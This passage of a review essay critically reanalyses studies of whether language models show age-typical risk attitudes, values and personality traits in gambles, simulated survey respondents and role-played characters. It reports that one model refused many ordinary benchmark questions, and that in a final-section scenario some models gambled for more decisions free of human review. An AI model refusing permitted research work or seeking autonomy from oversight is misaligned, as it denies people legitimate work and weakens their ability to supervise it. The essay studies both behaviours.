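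*The Generation Gap* shows a question on which ChatGPT's answer was far from those of all six age groups. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings pushes models to extreme positions, such as extreme atheism. If young people are nearer to that extreme than older people, such a model is closest to the young but more extreme than they are. This fits the idea that models have no age-typical disposition at least as well as the idea that they have a youthful one.

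The survey is also cross-sectional, so a model's apparent lean towards young people's values could reflect when those people were born rather than their age. Its categories cover religion and politics far more than risk or rivalry, so even a real lean towards young people's values would be weak evidence about the model's attitude to either risk or rivalry.

### Gambles with no age attached

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on risk. In their basic task, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount varies from 5 to 15 tokens, and each choice is repeated 50 times. The *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the safe option. The gamble yields 10 tokens on average, so a model that maximises expected value chooses it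 over 9 sure tokens and is indifferent at 10. If the model takes the sure tokens at 10, its measured certainty equivalent is about 9.5.

Most recent models come very close to that. OpenAI's full-size models moved towards it with successive releases, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The models released earlier were more cautious.

The trend has exceptions. OpenAI's smallest models became more cautious for several generations before also ending up near neutrality. The newer versions of Meta's Llama and Zhipu AI's GLM were more cautious than their predecessors on purely numerical gambles.

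The researchers tested whether it matters who benefits by telling the models whose tokens were at stake. The table gives some of the certainty equivalents.

| Model | Its own tokens | A human's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
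| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models tested were more cautious with a human's tokens than with their own. They have apparently learned that people dislike risk, or that one should be careful with other people's property.

Even so, they took far more risk than people do. In the German lottery experiment, people aged 18 to 30 switched to the certain sum at about 63% of the gamble's average payout, and people over 70 at about 30%. GPT-5.6 switches at 95%, and even the cautious GPT-4.1 switched at 76%. The comparison is rough, because euros are worth something to a German and tokens are worth nothing to a model. However, large sums didn't close the gap. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average prize to 10 million dollars, the most cautious model they reported, Claude Sonnet 5, still valued the gamble at about 76% of its average payout. (That gamble was milder,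 because the worst outcome still paid half the average.)

A mixture of ages can't easily produce these choices, because a weighted average of how often each age group gambles can't exceed the highest of those rates. If even young people often refuse to gamble when they could take 9 sure tokens, no weighting of the ages would produce a model that almost always gambles.

The abruptness of the switch is further evidence. Suppose a model imitated a typical young German in half of its runs, valuing the gamble at 6.3 tokens, and a typical German over 70 in the other half, valuing it at 3.0. It would gamble about half the time when the alternative was 5 or 6 sure tokens, and never when it was 7. Most of the leading models instead switched from always gambling to never gambling when the sure amount rose by a single step. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek switched more gradually in several tests, so the argument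 is weaker for them.

That leaves the models with either a fixed disposition or none. A disposition typical of 20-year-olds doesn't fit, since these models are much bolder. They could be imitating a particular kind of person, such as an economist who calculates the average payout, but economists of any age can do that.

### Arithmetic or temperament

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models look neutral because they calculate the expected value and act on it. Earlier models were closer to neutrality when they saw all the options together or had room to reason in writing, both of which make the calculation easier. The newest models also gave nearly the same answers however the researchers worded the question, as expected if they were calculating. Claude Opus 5 is the exception. The paper describes it as more stable than the other models, but the paper's figures show that its answers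 varied more.

Older models could usually do the arithmetic too. The researchers had two other models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most of the models tested had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these choices, and it was rarely wrong. The older models more often chose against it because of details in the story. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share in which the reasoning ignored the story entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this evidence is consistent with the choices themselves.

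These results support the critics' prediction that training on checkable problems would replace human attitudes to risk with expected-value calculation. They don't show that this training was the cause, because the companies changed many things between one model and the next.

The details of a scenario still influence some choices. In one scenario, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a steady return and a riskier fund with a higher average return. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious here, though they were almost indifferent to risk elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the realistic scenarios, and its written answer on the pension fund gave the reason that retired teachers could not recover from a bad decade. Text about pensions is full of advice to be careful with other people's retirement savings, so a model can be cautious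 here without imitating an old person.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the questions, including every one about its own tokens, that the researchers left it out of their comparisons. Refusing a question doesn't show a preference for the sure amount.

Earlier work had looked for the source of models' caution in post-training. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that training models to behave ethically may make them more careful as the stakes rise, citing a paper by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng first released in 2024. Four of the six models in their test of stakes became more cautious with larger sums. But people also become more cautious when more money is at stake, so the models may have copied this from human writing.

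None of these experiments included cues to age, so they are evidence against a mixture that affects plain numerical choices, but not against one that appears when the conversation suggests a speaker's age.

### Telling a model how old someone is

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models 400 descriptions of invented people, 100 from each of four age groups. In the first test, each model had to classify the person as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. In the second, it had to role-play the person and divide 10 dollars between shares and safe government debt. The investment figures below use market returns for the whole period from 2000 to 2023.

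| Age of the invented person | Called risk-loving: Llama | Called risk-loving: OLMo | Dollars in shares: Llama | Dollars in shares: OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 34% | 44% | 6.51 | 6.97 |
| 30–40 | 25% | 42% | 5.84 | 6.99 |
| 40–50 | 25% | 33% | 6.23 | 6.87 |
| 50–60 | 12% | 22% | 4.31 | 6.40 |

Both models called a smaller share of older people than younger people risk-loving, which matches the direction of human surveys. If willingness to take risks follows a bell curve and a model calls everyone above a fixed threshold risk-loving, the fall from 34% to 12% corresponds to 0.76 standard deviations, and the fall from 44% to 22% corresponds to 0.62. The German panel implies a fall of between 0.21 and 0.66 standard deviations over the same thirty years, so one model's age difference is near the top of the human range and the other's is above it.

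The difference between the sexes is much more exaggerated. Llama classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving, and OLMo classified 66% and 4.5%. Under the same assumptions, these gaps are 1.6 and 2.1 standard deviations, compared with about a third to a half of a standard deviation in surveys of people.

A model can estimate the difference between age groups correctly and still exaggerate it in its answers, so exaggeration alone doesn't show stereotyping. If 60% of young people and 40% of older people are bold, the best single guess is "bold" for every young person and "cautious" for every older one. A model that always gives its best guess turns a gap of 20 percentage points into one of 100. Liu, Yang and Tam set their models to give the most probable answer every time, so some of the exaggeration could come from this setting.

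Other details in the descriptions may also have caused the age difference. Another language model wrote the descriptions, and the published example is a 28-year-old software engineer who enjoys hackathons and follows the stock market in the hope of new opportunities. If that model gave day trading to the young and savings plans to the old, Llama and OLMo may have responded to those details rather than to the stated age. Changing only the age in each description would separate its effect from that of the other details.

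The third test comes closest to measuring a disposition. The models role-played the same people and chose between lotteries and sure sums. From these choices, the researchers estimated the exponent α, which determines how much a larger prize adds to a gamble's appeal. Llama's α was 1.222 when it played people in their twenties and 1.215 when it played people in their fifties. OLMo's was 1.005 for both. The researchers found no significant differences by age or sex in α or in how heavily the models weighed losses.

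The same models that described older people as cautious therefore didn't choose between lotteries more cautiously when playing them, even though they had learned what people say about age and risk. The first test is in any case better evidence of knowledge than of a disposition, because the models were describing somebody else. A 20-year-old student can correctly say that pensioners are careful with money, whatever her own attitude to risk.

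Liu, Yang and Tam regard the lack of an age difference as a failure to reproduce human behaviour and suggest that the task was too complex for the models. That may be so, since both models are small. But risk tasks also show almost no average difference between younger and older people, so the models may have been roughly right about lotteries, though perhaps only because they ignored the stated age.

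The researchers' remedy could make the problem worse. They trained the models to prefer statements that fit each person's attitude to risk, but took those attitudes from the models' own classifications in the first test. If a model wrongly classifies almost all women as not liking risk, this training teaches it to speak accordingly whenever it plays a woman.

### Simulating real respondents

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had real people to compare with. They told GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of people who had taken part in lottery surveys in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing, then asked the models to choose as those people would. They summarised the choices with a number *r*, which is zero for someone indifferent to risk and higher for someone more cautious:

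| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The simulated people were more cautious than the real ones, except when o1-mini played respondents from Hong Kong. To see what the numbers mean, take one of the Sydney lotteries, an even chance of 0.50 or 20 dollars. In the model that Song and colleagues used, an amount *x* has the value *x*^(1−*r*)/(1−*r*), so the lottery is worth as much as a certain

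$$\left(\frac{0.5^{\,1-r}+20^{\,1-r}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

dollars. A typical real respondent would value it at about 7.30. GPT-4o's version of that respondent would value it at only 1.70, and o1-mini's at 5.60.

Models therefore seem to portray people as more cautious than they are, at least in these lotteries. This is consistent with the behaviour of the newer models that took fewer risks with a human's tokens than with their own. A model can underestimate people's appetite for risk while making riskier choices than people do by default, so its predictions about people and its own choices have to be measured separately.

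Song and colleagues don't report the effect of age separately, so their results can't show whether the simulated 60-year-olds differed from the simulated 25-year-olds as real people of those ages do. The simulated attitudes had much the same bell-shaped spread in every city, while the real ones varied in shape. When GPT-4o received the Nanjing prompts in Chinese instead of English, its *r* rose from 0.36 to 0.95, farther from the real 0.13. The respondents' ages and incomes were the same in both languages, so they can't explain the change.

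Stating an age didn't reliably help with values either. *The Generation Gap* tested ChatGPT by telling it to suppose it was an American in a given age range. In eight of the 13 categories, its answers came no closer to those of real Americans of that age. It did well on how often people get their news from the radio, answering that older people listen more. That is a familiar fact about old people, whereas their views on economic policy or migration are harder to guess from a stereotype.

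### Old people who seem middle-aged, and old people who seem too old

In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior*, Chu, Terhorst and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate a town whose inhabitants planned their days, talked to one another and bought meals. The main experiment had 11 inhabitants aged 22 to 35. When the researchers tried other ages, the elderly inhabitants behaved almost like middle-aged ones, and a seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired.

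They conjecture that this happened because people aged roughly 18 to 45 wrote most of the training text, but they give no figures for that text or for the elderly characters' behaviour. They also judged the characters partly on mentions of poor health, unfamiliar technology and traditional views. Many real 70-year-olds would mention none of these in a week of buying lunch.

In the second simulation, from *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 played 600 invented people of different ages and filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). The characters' extraversion and openness fell much more steeply with age than in real people. The characters were also more agreeable and conscientious than real people, and their neuroticism was too low and hardly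 varied with age.

A shortage of text by old people therefore can't fully explain why the town's elderly inhabitants seemed middle-aged, since the same model could portray old people as very different from young ones. The difference between the tasks is a more likely reason. A personality questionnaire has direct questions about things people associate with age, such as whether someone enjoys parties. The town's planning prompt ran to about 7,100 characters, and much of it was about energy, money, which places were open and work routines. Some of these call for the same action at any age, such as having lunch when hungry.

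Longitudinal research shows that the Big Five traits change with age. For instance, people become more assertive between 20 and 40, and assertiveness is part of extraversion. Bai and colleagues state at one point that the Big Five remain invariant across age, which conflicts with this research and with their own method of comparing how traits change with age in real and simulated people. Their comparison requires only the weaker premise that the age pattern is similar in different human populations.

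More detailed characters matched the human age curves more closely. The total distance from the curves fell from 70 to 51 when the model wrote each character as if for a novel, and to 24 when it played characters from published fiction. For extraversion, however, the novelistic method increased the distance from 21 to 31, although the paper's text describes extraversion as corrected. The result for published characters is also ambiguous, because DeepSeek-V3 may have been trained on text about them. If so, it was reproducing human authors' descriptions rather than inferring how age affects personality.

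In both simulations, a model played characters on request. The results suggest that stating an age can have almost no effect or too large an effect, depending on the task, so a single role-play test is a poor guide to how strongly a model associates age with behaviour.

### Life events instead of birthdays

People's dispositions may change because of marriage, work or retirement rather than age itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models imitate such changes in *Do AI Personas Grow?*. They wrote 100 characters, one for each combination of two sexes, five world regions and ten personalities. Each personality had one trait that was very high or very low. They gave the characters no age, though events such as graduation and retirement imply one.

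Each of 11 models played every character. Each character filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, learned of a life event, wrote a first-person reflection on it and filled in the questionnaire again. There were 11 events, including a promotion, a divorce, the birth of a child and a chronic illness. The 11 events and five traits make 55 combinations, and human research gives a definite direction of change for 27 of them.

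The characters' scores often changed, but hardly more often where people's scores are known to change with age. In a typical combination where the direction of change in people is known, between 44% and 84% of characters changed noticeably, depending on the model. In a typical combination where it is not known, between 42% and 82% did. Across the models, the characters' scores moved in the same direction as people's in 14 of the 27 combinations (52%), about what chance would produce.

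The best model, Kimi K2, matched 19. A model guessing at random would do that well about 2.6% of the time, but if eleven models guessed independently, at least one would do that well about 25% of the time. Kimi K2's score is therefore weak evidence that it had learned the human pattern.

Conscientiousness shows what the models were doing instead. The percentages are medians across the models.

| Event | Change in real people | Characters who rose | Characters who fell |
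|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation | Up | 35% | 17% |
| Starting work | Up | 58% | 7% |
| Promotion | Up | 69% | 5% |
| Unemployment | Down | 45% | 10% |
| Retirement | Down | 64% | 7% |
| Birth of a child | Down | 33% | 22% |
| Chronic illness | Down | 33% | 17% |

Conscientiousness rose more often than it fell after each of the 11 events, including the four not in the table. The models made nearly everyone more conscientious, so they were right about graduates and new employees, but all of them got retirement wrong. Openness fell more often than it rose after every event, and agreeableness usually rose.

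A fixed rule that every event makes people more conscientious and agreeable, and less outgoing, open and neurotic, would get the direction right in 16 of the 27 combinations, two more than the models did. The models' answers did vary somewhat with the event, since neuroticism rose after divorce and illness but fell after most of the others. But their overall success doesn't require detailed knowledge of how life events change people.

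Wang and colleagues also conclude that the changes were usually smaller than in people. They took a change of 0.035 to 0.14 points on the five-point scale as the human range, and only 11% to 16% of the models' responses fell within it. This comparison is less informative than it looks because a single changed answer moves a trait score by at least 0.1 points, so the responses counted as too small showed no change at all. Depending on the model, 15% to 54% of responses showed no change, and another 10% to 32% showed a change that was too large.

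The human range also describes average changes, but the researchers applied it to individual characters. Real people's changes vary widely around the average. If those changes averaged 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.44, only about one person in ten would fall within the range, a smaller share than among the models' characters.

The most striking result is how alike the characters' reactions were. Within one model, the changes after the same event had a typical standard deviation of 0.19 points. Wang and colleagues compare this with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8 and describe the variation as compressed three- to four-fold. Their human range, however, appears to describe how much people differ in a trait at one time, not how much their changes differ. If scores have a standard deviation σ at both times and the two sets of scores have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the changes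 is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With σ at 0.7 and ρ at 0.8, that is 0.44, so the compression would be a little over twofold. The characters also answered again within minutes, while people in such studies usually do so months or years later, which leaves more time for other things to happen to them. The models' characters probably react too uniformly, but less so than the published figure implies.

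Sex and region made almost no difference to the changes. Similarly, Llama and OLMo made the same lottery choices whatever the character's age. A description can give a character a distinct starting point without affecting what the model does with it afterwards.

In a further check on eight models, scores moved 1.6 to 9 times as far after an event as when the characters simply took the questionnaire twice, so the changes weren't just noise. Most of the larger changes also kept their direction after three unrelated exchanges. But changes in scores barely correlated with changes in what the characters chose to do in short scenarios (0.003 to 0.105). People's questionnaire answers and their choices in risk tasks also correlate at around 0.1 or lower, so a model's answers about its character may predict the character's choices no better than people's answers predict their own.

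The models made a newly retired character unusually diligent, whereas a model with an age mixture should make the character somewhat more like the retired people in its training text. The result fits a default character who responds to any news by resolving to do better, perhaps because post-training favours that attitude. The researchers tested only post-trained models, not their base versions.

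### Autonomy, rank and untrained personas

These studies come closest to testing a wish for power in a scenario where an AI chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review. It can take a guaranteed number out of every 100, or a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol took the gamble over a guaranteed 34, while Claude Opus 5 chose the guarantee even when it was only 14.

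Gemini and GPT-5.6 justified the gamble with the same calculation they used for tokens. A young man who gambles for more freedom from his boss usually wants the freedom, but these models may only have been maximising the one number in the question. They could then choose more autonomy without any drive to obtain it.

The researchers count Opus 5's choice as risk aversion, but the model may have turned down the gamble because it didn't want the prize, whatever its attitude to risk. The model wrote that independent decisions were not valuable for their own sake and that people should extend trust gradually.

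The autonomy scenario has no rival and nobody to intimidate, so it doesn't test dominance. None of these seven studies told a model its age and then gave it a chance to threaten or outrank someone. A negotiation would work well for this. The model could play a seller who is undercut by a competitor and can respond with threats, better service or retreat. The researchers could set the seller's age at 22, 45 or 70 and keep everything else the same.

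The studies also provide little evidence about base models, where an age mixture should be easiest to find. One of the six models in *The Generation Gap*, Mistral-7B-v0.1, appears from its name to be a base model. Its distance from the age groups followed a clear trend in nine of the 13 categories, compared with six for ChatGPT. Age patterns in values may therefore exist before post-training, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

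A better test would compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Researchers would take texts by real writers aged 20, 45 and 70, remove all direct mentions of age, and cut each text off where the writer has to accept or refuse a gamble. Both models would then continue the texts. If the base model's choices varied with the writer's age and the assistant's did not, post-training would probably explain the difference. If neither varied, the base model might have no age mixture, or it might have failed to recognise the writers' ages, so the researchers would also have to test whether it could recognise them.
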